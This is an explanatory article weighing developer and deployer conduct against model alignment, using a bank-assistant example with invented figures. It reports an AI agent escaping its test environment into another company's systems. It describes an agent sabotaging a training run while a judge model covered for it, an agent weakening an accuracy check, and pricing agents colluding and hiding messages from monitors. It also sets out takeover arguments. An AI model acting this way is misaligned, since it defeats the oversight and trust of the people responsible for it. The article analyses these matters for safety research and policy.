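# Developer and Deployer Conduct versus Model Alignment in AI Safety

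## What is being compared, and what "matters more" can mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers present failures, such as a chatbot that gives a customer false advice, and possible catastrophes, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its operators' control. Much of the field's technical work focuses on models, the large trained programs that write text and code and increasingly take actions for people. Researchers call a model aligned when it behaves as people meant it to. Other work, much of it in law, economics and safety engineering, focuses on the companies that build the models and the organisations and people who use them. It covers what they decide, what they gain from those decisions and who can hold them accountable.

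The disagreement is mostly about whether better-behaved models or better-behaved companies would prevent more harm. People who argue over this often have different questions in mind, and on some readings both sides can be right.

### The chain from developer to user

A bank's phone app might include a customer service assistant that can answer a question about a card payment or reverse the payment. The bank pays another company for access to the language model behind the assistant. That company, which trained the model and decided how to release it, is the developer. The bank, which puts the system to work for a purpose, is the deployer, and the customer is the user. Itaú, a Brazilian bank, runs an assistant of this sort on OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI's *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), the first phase reached about 300,000 customers, and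 Itaú has its own platform, IARA, for governing its AI.

Real chains are often longer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, place one or more intermediate firms between the developer and the bank, each adapting the model for a narrower use. At the end of the chain they add a recipient, who is affected by the system's action but had no part in it. They call the intermediate firms "deployers" and the bank a "professional user", whereas under the EU AI Act the developer is the "provider" and an organisation in the bank's position is the "deployer". A finding about "deployers" can therefore concern different kinds of company in different studies.

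The firms along the chain know different things about the model and its use. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not how customers will use them. The intermediate firms adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less skilled. The bank understands its own use best but may never hear of a weakness that the developer found months earlier. For example, the developer might know that its model invents fee rules when a customer presses it, while only the bank knows that the assistant is allowed to waive fees.

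### Alignment, conduct, accountability, liability

Model alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour follows the intentions and limits it was meant to follow. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, leaves open whose intentions these are. They may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the bank instructs its assistant to steer customers towards expensive loans, a model that complies is aligned with the bank but works against the customer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating alignment with safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people. Makers who equate the two can stop looking for such harm.

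Conduct is what developers, deployers and users decide and do, together with the values and incentives behind it. It includes misuse, where a person sets out to cause harm with an AI system, and the choice of safeguards around a model, such as filters, access limits, monitors and human checks. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that four of the largest American banks would let a customer's outside AI agent look at accounts but not move money on its own. This safeguard applies whether or not the agent is well aligned.

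The idea of accountability comes from the study of government, where *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gave a much-used definition. An actor is accountable when it must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if the forum rarely imposes them. Publication alone does not make an actor accountable, because no particular body has to examine what the actor published. A developer that posts a long safety document is transparent, but it isn't accountable until someone can question it about the document and impose consequences for a bad answer.

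Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is one form of accountability. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ask whether the bank, the company that built the model, or the supplier of the data should be liable when an AI system rejects a loan applicant because of biased training data. India's Consumer Protection Act places liability on manufacturers, sellers and service providers. Kumar and colleagues read those categories as probably covering all three parties, but the Act has no rule for dividing liability among them.

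Each of these can be present without the others. The bank's model may respect every limit while no regulator ever asks how the bank chose the limits. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) allows for the reverse, in which an institution uses a poorly aligned model, perhaps because a better one would cost more, but keeps it under control and answers for it. A careful developer can still release a model with a flaw that its tests missed, and a careless developer can avoid such flaws by luck. A developer can also be accountable without being liable. An ombudsman may be able to question the developer of a free chatbot in public, but the Indian Act does not cover free services, so the developer may owe an injured user nothing under that law.

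DeBardeleben distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether the model will behave well, from accountability, which concerns what happens when it does not. He adds that liability disciplines the organisation and affects the model only through the organisation's choices about how to deploy it.

### Four meanings of "matters more"

The claim that company conduct matters more than model alignment may mean that conduct accounts for the larger share of the harm AI has done so far. Researchers can gather evidence on this claim by assigning a cause or responsible party to each incident in a database of reported incidents and counting the results. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, coded 9,001 incidents by the organisations involved, using the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer.

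Even that requires judgement. Two language models did the coding, and they agreed less about who had deployed a system (Cohen's kappa of 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about who had provided it (0.86 to 0.92). One of the source databases had listed the hackers who exploited a Meta system as deployers alongside Meta. A larger difficulty is that identifying an organisation does not show whether its model or its managers misbehaved. Systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI harms also remain limited for most risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

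A second claim is about a factor's but-for effect, which is how much the risk would have fallen if someone had corrected that factor and left the rest alone. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) similarly defines a cause of a case of disease as something without which the case would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, with other conditions held fixed. Experiments give the clearest evidence of but-for effects because the experimenter can change either the model or the people's instructions while keeping the other fixed. Accident investigators use the same reasoning with weaker evidence, because they cannot rerun the accident.

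A cause's share of an outcome is easily mistaken for its but-for effect, which is how much of the outcome would not have happened without it. Global health statistics assign each death one cause, and *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* describes how this creates the illusion that removing a cause would remove exactly the deaths listed under it. That would be true only if the causes were independent, which they rarely are. Some researchers use shares to separate what is known from what is not, without proposing an intervention. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of breast cancer, where a figure of about 25% for the major known risk factors has been used to suggest that the other 75% is still unexplained.

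A regulator or donor with a fixed budget needs to know the effect per unit of cost. This requires both a but-for estimate and a cost estimate, and economic models are usually used to reason about the two together. A common shortcut leaves out the cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the risk-management standard ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood and impact, then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. That is sensible for deciding where to look first, but it can direct most of the money to a large problem that spending does little to reduce.

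The remaining claim is about which matters more in future catastrophes. Past incidents provide little evidence about disasters that have not occurred, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and expert judgement. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in several rounds in late 2025, and each expert saw the others' reasoning. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10%. The experts held governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for acting.

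This is weak evidence for the conduct side. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a blend of who can act, who ought to act and whose failure to act lets the harm happen, and only the last of these concerns causal weight. They stress that their probabilities summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The risk categories also do not divide cleanly into conduct and alignment. Two risks tied for the highest average severity. Competition between developers or states is plainly conduct, but the dangerous capabilities category combines harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failure.

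### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the meanings differ. The bank's assistant can have three faults. The model may be badly aligned and sometimes break the bank's limits (M). The developer may have left out safeguards, such as a monitor that blocks suspicious transfers (D). The bank may let the assistant act without human oversight (U). With none of these faults, the chance of serious harm is zero.

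| Faults present | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| M alone | 2% |
| D alone | 1% |
| U alone | 1% |
| M and D | 20% |
| M and U | 10% |
| D and U | 3% |
| M, D and U | 50% |

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes fault tree analysis, in which an analyst starts from a hazard and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The aim is a design in which no single failure is enough to cause the hazard. The paper calls work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" safety and the assessment of a system in its setting "downstream" safety. The same robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory, a point close to the claim that safety is not a property of models. In the bank's case, M and D are upstream and U is downstream, and the problem comes from their combination.

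Now suppose all three faults are present and someone can repair one.

| Repair | Risk left | Reduction | Cost in units | Percentage points gained per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3% | 94% | 40 | 1.2 |
| D | 10% | 80% | 10 | 4 |
| U | 20% | 60% | 5 | 6 |

The model ranks first by but-for effect, because repairing it cuts the risk from 50% to 3%, a fall of 47 percentage points, or 94% of the original risk. The order reverses when the ranking is by gain per unit of cost, which puts the bank's oversight first. People arguing for either alignment or oversight could therefore cite this table accurately.

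The reductions add up to 234%, so they cannot be shares of a whole. If fifty of a hundred banks with all three faults suffered serious harm, repairing the models would have prevented 47 of those cases and adding the safeguards would have prevented 40. At least 37 cases are therefore counted in both reductions, because either repair alone would have prevented them. Rothman and Greenland make the same point with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 per 100,000 a year. It would be 3 without the smoking and 4 without the drinking, so 75% of the cases are attributable to smoking and 67% to alcohol. Rothman and Greenland write that the sum of such percentages has "no upper limit". *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites real estimates for five risk factors in deaths from oesophageal cancer that total 115.8%.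 Dividing the bank's 50% into shares that do add up is a separate task, with its own rules in law and mathematics.

A but-for effect also depends on what else is already working. Repairing the model lowers the risk by 47 points when everything is broken, but by only 2 points when the safeguards and the oversight are in place. Combinations also matter to a buyer, since repairing both D and U costs 15 units and leaves a risk of 2%, slightly better than the 3% that remains after spending 40 units on the model. Other invented numbers could favour the model on every measure, so the example shows only that different measures can produce different rankings.

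An incident coder who must enter one cause per case would have trouble with these fifty banks, because the entry depends on what the coder looks for. A coder looking for the check that should have caught the error would enter "no oversight" for all fifty, while one looking for the component that acted wrongly would enter "model" each time.

Study design can affect the answer just as much. Rothman and Greenland retell an old example about chickens whose legs turn yellow only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees one strain turn yellow and concludes that the trait is genetic. A farmer who owns only the susceptible strain and varies the feed concludes that diet is the cause. Similarly, a researcher who compares many companies using one model will find that the differences come from the companies, while one who tests many models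 in a fixed setting will attribute them to the models.

### Why the two sides are hard to separate

A model is aligned or misaligned because of how a developer trained it, though the example treats its alignment as a fault on the same footing as the others. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, observes that every feature of an AI assistant is one its developer chose, maintains and may revise. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further, arguing that a model carries the judgement of the many people who shaped it, and that whoever assigns responsibility has to trace it back through all of them.

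Developer conduct and model alignment can be hard to separate. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of its test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks and had reduced its tendency to refuse such work. Reducing that tendency was a decision by the developer, and it changed the model's dispositions.

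If "developer conduct" is defined too broadly, attributing harm to it is true but useless. Rothman and Greenland discuss a similar problem with a 1960 claim that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. They answer that if "environment" means everything that is not genetic, the right figure is 100%, for cancer and for every other disease, because some such factor is present in every case. Likewise, if "developer conduct" includes every choice that went into a model, then 100% of any harm in which the model played a part can be attributed to it. That figure gives no reason to prefer one remedy to another.

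Alignment also doesn't depend only on how well the developer behaved. Developers often cannot predict how a model will come to act, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges, so good intentions and generous budgets can still produce a bad model. A model's alignment can also affect how people oversee it. Reed and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to check an AI system's suggestions may drift into approving them unread. A better model plausibly speeds this drift. Suppose the bank has human reviewers, so that only M and D are present and the risk is 20%. Repairing the model should lower the risk to 1%. If the bank then dismisses its reviewers because the assistant has become so reliable, the risk settles at 3%. The repair is still well worth making, but it has also led the bank to change its oversight, so the condition "the rest left alone" no longer holds.

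The comparison still makes sense if it is about the effect of further work. We can compare what more work on the model's behaviour would change, given the current safeguards and oversight, with what more work on safeguards, release decisions and oversight would change, given the current model. Incentives and accountability act one stage earlier, by influencing both kinds of work. Suppose a liability rule frightens the developer into repairing both M and D, and the bank's risk falls from 50% to 1%. Much of that fall comes from a better-aligned model, but none of it would have happened without the rule.

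## The arguments for each side

Much of the dispute rests on general arguments about what a model can know, who can be punished, and whether anyone could control a system more capable than its makers. Several of these arguments depend on facts that researchers could check, but none of them measures how much conduct or alignment matters.

### Conduct comes first

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers cannot prevent misuse by training better models. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

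1. Whether a piece of text does harm usually depends on facts outside the request, such as who will receive it and what will accompany it.
2. Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep those facts from it.
3. So even a well-aligned model cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. Defences against misuse therefore belong mainly outside the model.

Critics of relying on model alignment use phishing as their main example. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline at work. The danger is in the page behind the link, and the model that writes the email is not shown it. The model could avoid all phishing only by refusing to write emails, which would also stop honest marketing. Would-be bioterrorists would likewise mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Even a model that never wrote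 anything false could help a disinformation campaign by summarising true news stories, to which the campaign then adds misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses to stop phishing. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal more about the user's intent than any single request does.

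Their claim is narrower than their title suggests, because it is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown consented. Many developers have their models refuse all nudity anyway, because that inconveniences users far less than refusing all emails would. So the case for a refusal depends partly on how many harmless requests it would block.

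Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that aligning models is useful, so the remaining disagreement is about how often a model has enough context to act well.

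Models may have more information about an attack as they do more of the work themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI system that scans social media profiles, writes the phishing email, takes over the account, steals information and hides its traces. A model that carried out the whole attack would have most of the information that a model writing only the email lacks. An attacker could still divide the work among separate accounts, but this takes more effort and leaves more for the company hosting the model to notice.

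Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, also favours detection over refusal. He gives the example of a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons and 10% for bad ones. If refusal is the only defence, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, but with monitoring, any of those attempts could get the attacker caught. But Barak expects AI models to do some of the monitoring, and those models will need to resist manipulation and interpret rules sensibly.

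An external defence against one model can depend on the alignment of another. DeBardeleben describes simulated experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. A second model, acting as judge, did not report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

#### Delegated judgement

Safety engineers make a more general case for looking beyond the model. According to Shubhendra Pal Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy*, Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from a whole system, never from a single component, and so must be controlled at the system level. The earlier bank example fits this view, since the risk there came from combinations of faults. But repairing the model still removed most of that risk, so the argument doesn't settle where to spend effort.

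Singhal applies Leveson's idea to responsibility, tracing a model's judgement to the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles it is meant to follow. He compares the model to the sociologist Bruno Latour's speed bump, which slows drivers as an engineer intended long after the engineer has gone home. When people say that a model "went rogue", they mean that it crossed a line that other people had drawn, in a situation those people had not foreseen.

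Developers also set many of these limits themselves. Their safety frameworks list the dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set level. Meta's framework, for example, commits the company to proceed only if catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels, but Meta decides what is acceptable. Singhal contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard under which society's values determine what risk is tolerable. He concludes that the frameworks provide security, in the sense of enforcing their owner's policy, which is different from showing that the whole system is safe.

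This argument is more about words than results. Singhal accepts that safeguards on models are necessary and leaves open how effective they are. An argument about what safety "really" means is also hard to win because, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), there is no consensus on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. The more useful point is that a developer that sets the limits and judges its own compliance can satisfy its framework while others bear a risk they never accepted.

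Parts of Singhal's account favour work on models. He acknowledges that training can produce behaviour that none of the contributors expected. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. He also warns that a flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. A flaw in a popular model can endanger the customers of every bank that uses it, which is more people than a single bank would endanger by neglecting its oversight.

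#### Many hands and crumple zones

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed this difficulty, the problem of many hands, as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. Another is the habit of blaming the computer.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" (2019) refers to a human operator who is blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the bank, this might be a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of the assistant's suggested transfers a day. She could lose her job for approving a bad one, even though managers set her workload and the developer built the assistant.

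Singhal thinks that AI companies have reversed the pattern of blaming the nearest employee, so that people blame the model instead of the people behind it. Either pattern could distort a count of what causes AI harm, by overstating the importance of individual carelessness when investigators blame the employee, or of misalignment when they blame the model.

#### Consequences that never reach the model

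DeBardeleben starts from deterrence. If a scientist weakens an accuracy check so that a failing simulation can finish, she knows that colleagues may find out and that her career may suffer. An AI agent with the same task might weaken the same check, but it has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, and a court can punish the company, but none of this gives the agent a personal stake at the moment it acts. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

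DeBardeleben partly agrees with the objection that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that it is enough to hold the company liable. But he argues that liability determines who pays after a failure, and something else has to prevent the bad action. The company has to turn its liability into practical checks, such as narrow permissions, changes that staff can undo, and a reviewer separate from the agent that proposed the action. He is wary of giving AI systems something to lose, because a system with an interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its faults.

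He also points to how Anthropic released two models in June 2026. The company reported low levels of misaligned behaviour in Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but limited the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted users because the underlying ability to attack computer systems could do serious damage. In this case, at least, a developer did not treat a good alignment result as sufficient.

A dishonest employee may behave well for fear of dismissal. An AI agent without that fear is constrained only by its training and the limits placed on it. Organisations therefore need other measures to replace deterrence, but this difference does not show that those measures matter more than alignment, because the lack of deterrence makes both more important.

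### Alignment comes first

Checks of this kind assume that people can still understand and stop the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that this assumption will fail. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The case for putting alignment first can be set out as follows:

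1. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task.
2. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its makers intend.
3. A system with other goals would have reason to take control from people, and it would be able to.
4. A careful developer who builds such a system will therefore lose control of it, just as a careless one would.

MIRI considers human extinction the default outcome unless governments halt the development of advanced AI, and its research leadership puts the probability at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response soon. If MIRI is right, good intentions help only when they lead a developer not to build advanced AI.

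Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why careful testing might not be enough. Engineers who send a spacecraft to Mars can only approximate the Martian atmosphere in their tests, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because its makers had not anticipated everything it would encounter. The book presents control of a superhuman AI as a harder version of the same problem. Developers would have to test the system while it was too weak to escape them, then rely on those results once it was strong enough to escape.

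#### Do capable systems acquire the wrong goals?

Small experiments support part of the second premise. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers trained an AI agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The agent had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended, even though they had rewarded the behaviour they wanted.

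The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system might seek power and resources whatever its final goal is, because they are useful for almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine two objections to this idea as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is better than people at virtually all mental work.

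The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may be no more useful to a system than a moderate amount, and that trying to overpower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system that was sufficiently superior to people. They also argue that more power does little for a system whose goal has an end point, such as having fun tonight, but would help one whose goal has none, such as maximising pleasure with no limit of time or place.

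Another objection is that training may produce competing habits instead of a single goal, and that such a system might never pursue power consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and so could work out how power would be useful. Even without planning, its training would have selected habits for their usefulness, and these might include seeking power. They concede that a system driven by habits, or by goals with an end point, could be misaligned yet less likely to attempt a takeover. They call the argument credible but not established.

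Direct evidence is limited. Pierucci and colleagues cite a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking in the AI systems of its time. The review's explanation was that those systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. This may be correct, but it also means the absence of examples could not count against the theory.

#### Would there be only one chance?

Lawfare's review of the book identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question affects the Mars analogy. Barak doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a distinct moment. He assumes that future systems will largely be bigger versions of present ones, in which case developers can try out safety methods on today's models and learn from their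 failures.

Barak also thinks that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He compares it to Kim Jong Un, whom he considers one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived and whose country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. The comparison shows that people can live alongside a dangerous, hostile power. But North Korea's neighbours and rivals are at least as capable as it is, so the comparison is less reassuring about a system more capable than everyone trying to contain it.

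But Barak also says that nobody yet knows how to make AI follow its instructions as reliably as high-stakes uses require, or how to keep it doing so when an adversary supplies part of its input. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, and he doubts that AI developers have that long. So one can reject Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence and still accept that alignment is a serious unsolved problem.

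#### Is "do not build it" a point about conduct?

Yudkowsky and Soares's remedy is for people to stop, which is a matter of conduct. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of their book's online supplement, they write that sympathetic officials in Washington cannot solve the problem unless far more officials in the United States and other countries get involved. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's Malo Bourgon, discusses a treaty. An agreement matters because a company that stops alone may leave the work to its competitors.

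The bank example shows how alignment can be the main problem while conduct is the main remedy. Suppose nobody can repair the bank's model at any price, and the model can get around every safeguard and human reviewer. Misalignment then accounts for nearly all of the risk, but the bank can reduce that risk only by not switching the model on.

The argument supports restraint, and laws that require it of everyone, much more than it supports ordinary corporate responsibility. If the premises hold, a company that publishes its test results, employs a careful safety team and then builds the system anyway has achieved very little.

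### Better alignment raises the stakes of conduct

If developers solve alignment, it will matter a great deal whose wishes the system follows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take control from people, while an aligned one would use the same power for whoever directed it, and that person might want to rule everyone else. A dictator could not carry out a long plan with a system that ignored his instructions, so misuse on this scale depends on a fair degree of alignment.

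A simple formula shows what follows. Let *a* be the degree of alignment, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Let *t* be the chance that a completely misaligned system causes a catastrophe, and *m* the chance that the people who direct a completely aligned system use it to cause one. If the two dangers mix in proportion, the total risk is:

risk = (1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*

With illustrative values of 50% for *t* and 10% for *m*, complete alignment reduces the risk from 50% to 10%. Halving *m* to 5% through better laws and better leaders would not reduce the risk if *a* is 0, because nobody can direct the system. It would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points if *a* is 0.5, and by 5 points if *a* is 1. Alignment reduces the total risk whenever *m* is smaller than *t*, and every improvement in alignment makes the conduct of the people in charge more important.

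#### Whether the trade-off is real

The formula works only if the two dangers trade off smoothly, and they may not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that partial alignment might be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system a reliable tool for a would-be dictator. But a partially aligned system could also remain misaligned enough to be dangerous while following instructions well enough for one disastrous misuse.

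They also reject the idea that alignment leads to misuse by definition. That would follow only if the system served some people and ignored others. A system that gave weight to the interests of everyone with a moral claim need not be a danger to anyone.

However, anyone with enough access to a model can use alignment techniques to change whom it serves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common technique, people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Someone with bad aims can supply different preferences. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a variant in which a model gives the feedback, acknowledges that the method also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

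The number of people who can do this depends on the developer's decisions. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it, but retraining it requires a service that the developer must choose to offer. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that several current techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they examined only a few and call their conclusion speculative. They see less danger in work on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour more stable without making it more obedient.

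#### Coups

Seizing a country has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a dictator would no longer depend on other people if AI aligned with his commands could carry out the key functions of the state. Militaries that rely on AI would also make coups easier, because someone who gained control of the software would control the military.

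In a report summarised in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar add the possibility of secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the law and the public while covertly advancing the interests of a small group. An entire AI workforce could come from a few such systems. Foreign governments or officials might plant the loyalty, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the leaders of AI projects present the greatest risk, especially if they have replaced their staff with AI systems loyal to them.

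A secretly loyal system is well aligned with one person and badly aligned with everybody else. Tests that measure only whether the system obeys its developer would not reveal the problem if the developer's leader had caused it, so the remedy has to include checks on that leader.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of control. Anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other checks fail to correct it. The coup argument offers an explanation by describing how a ruler could do without the people who might have refused to cooperate, but it does not estimate how likely this is. Spreading powerful AI more widely is not automatically safer, because more people could then misuse it.

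#### Obedience or conscience

Developers could build AI that refuses to help with a coup, but such a system would sometimes have to disobey. Barak would rather have AI follow a detailed written specification and turn to broader moral principles only where the specification is unclear. He accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false and did not report it as an attack. He thinks people should write the rules and decide when to break them.

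Having an AI system follow a specification protects against it overriding people because of its own mistaken idea of the good, but makes a great deal depend on who writes the specification. Barak acknowledges that someone could write one that told an AI to do as much harm as possible. A specification could also forbid helping anyone seize power illegally, but then someone has to prevent a leader from quietly removing that rule.

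Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, goes further. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escapes their control, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards that power. If so, alignment research could raise the total risk even when it succeeds. In the formula, better alignment would bring forward the date at which both *t* and *m* become serious.

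Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for measures that reduce the risks of both AI takeover and misuse. Weaker competitive pressure, outside risk assessments and clearer liability would all plausibly do so. They consider this a substantial but not conclusive reason to give such measures more weight than narrow technical ones. Publishing a model's weights is less clear-cut, because it gives more people the means to misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few companies from holding all the power.

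They also think that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Once someone has released a system that is able and disposed to overpower humanity, institutions can do little. If people instead hand over control gradually, because each company or country fears falling behind, institutions could influence the outcome throughout. The case for focusing on conduct is therefore stronger if the danger develops slowly.

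### Institutions rather than good leaders

The coup argument implies that much depends on the character of a few people. Another view is that markets and laws will do more than those people to shape AI. Companies that don't supply what customers want tend to lose business to those that do, and laws limit what companies can sell. If AI improves gradually, these pressures will continue, and no single team will set the values of the first powerful system. Improving market rules and public institutions would then make more sense than worrying about which chief executive has the best motives.

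Competition may be weaker than this suggests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Competition among the three may still limit what their leaders can do, but a bad decision at one of them would affect a large part of the market at once.

Customers do not always want what is safe for others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies gain by making AI as useful as possible to paying customers, even where this weakens protection against misuse. The victim of a phishing email, for example, is not a customer of the company whose model wrote it. Barak expects demand for safety to grow as people rely on AI for more important work, but thinks the technology may change faster than markets and institutions can adapt. The argument for relying on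 institutions rather than leaders therefore depends mostly on rules that have not yet been written.

#### When each system is aligned but the group is not

Institutions would still matter if every model were aligned. Suppose two banks each use an AI agent to set fees, and each agent faithfully tries to earn its bank as much as possible. The agents might learn to keep fees high without any instruction to collude, and a test of either agent alone could miss this. Pierucci and colleagues cite market experiments in which AI agents divided up products or reduced competition without anyone telling them to.

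Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of what each agent may do, what monitors can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. They aim to make following the rules the most rewarding choice. They intend the graph to complement training, which it could not easily replace. A penalty influences an agent only if the agent's objective counts it as a loss, which depends on how people trained or instructed the agent. Monitors also have to see what the agents are doing, but some agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

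#### The social setting of alignment research

The same reasoning applies to alignment researchers. A method that makes models more obedient helps whoever uses it, including a company that wants to sell products sooner or a government that wants to watch its citizens. To know whether their work makes the world safer, researchers need some idea of who will use it and how, as well as technical skill.

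Researchers can start without a complete answer. A researcher who thinks misaligned AI is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a badly motivated person with aligned AI (*t* is far larger than *m*) can reasonably work on obedience first. Someone who thinks the reverse has reason to work on laws and institutions, or on alignment methods that are harder to repurpose.

### What experts expect

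Expert opinion is only of limited help in choosing between these positions. The survey by Saeri and colleagues does not separate them, because an expert who feared a misaligned superintelligence and one who feared a terrorist with an obedient model could both have scored its "dangerous capabilities" category highly.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* separates the camps more clearly, but it does not count how many people hold each view. People who hold what it calls the extinction doctrine also tend to expect that AI will soon automate AI research and dramatically speed up progress. This helps explain why they place little hope in markets or gradual regulation, which need time to work. The 90% figure from MIRI's research leadership comes from this camp and does not show how common the view is. To test the four positions, a survey would have to ask each expert for separate estimates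 of how likely a catastrophe is if alignment fails and if it succeeds, and how much each estimate would change with better institutions.

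## Economic models of incentives, racing and liability

Economists can test some of these arguments by modeling what a company gains from moving fast and what it loses in a disaster, then calculating what it would do to maximize its expected payoff. The results depend on the assumptions, so this method is better for showing which facts matter than for predicting the size of a risk.

### Spending safety gains on speed

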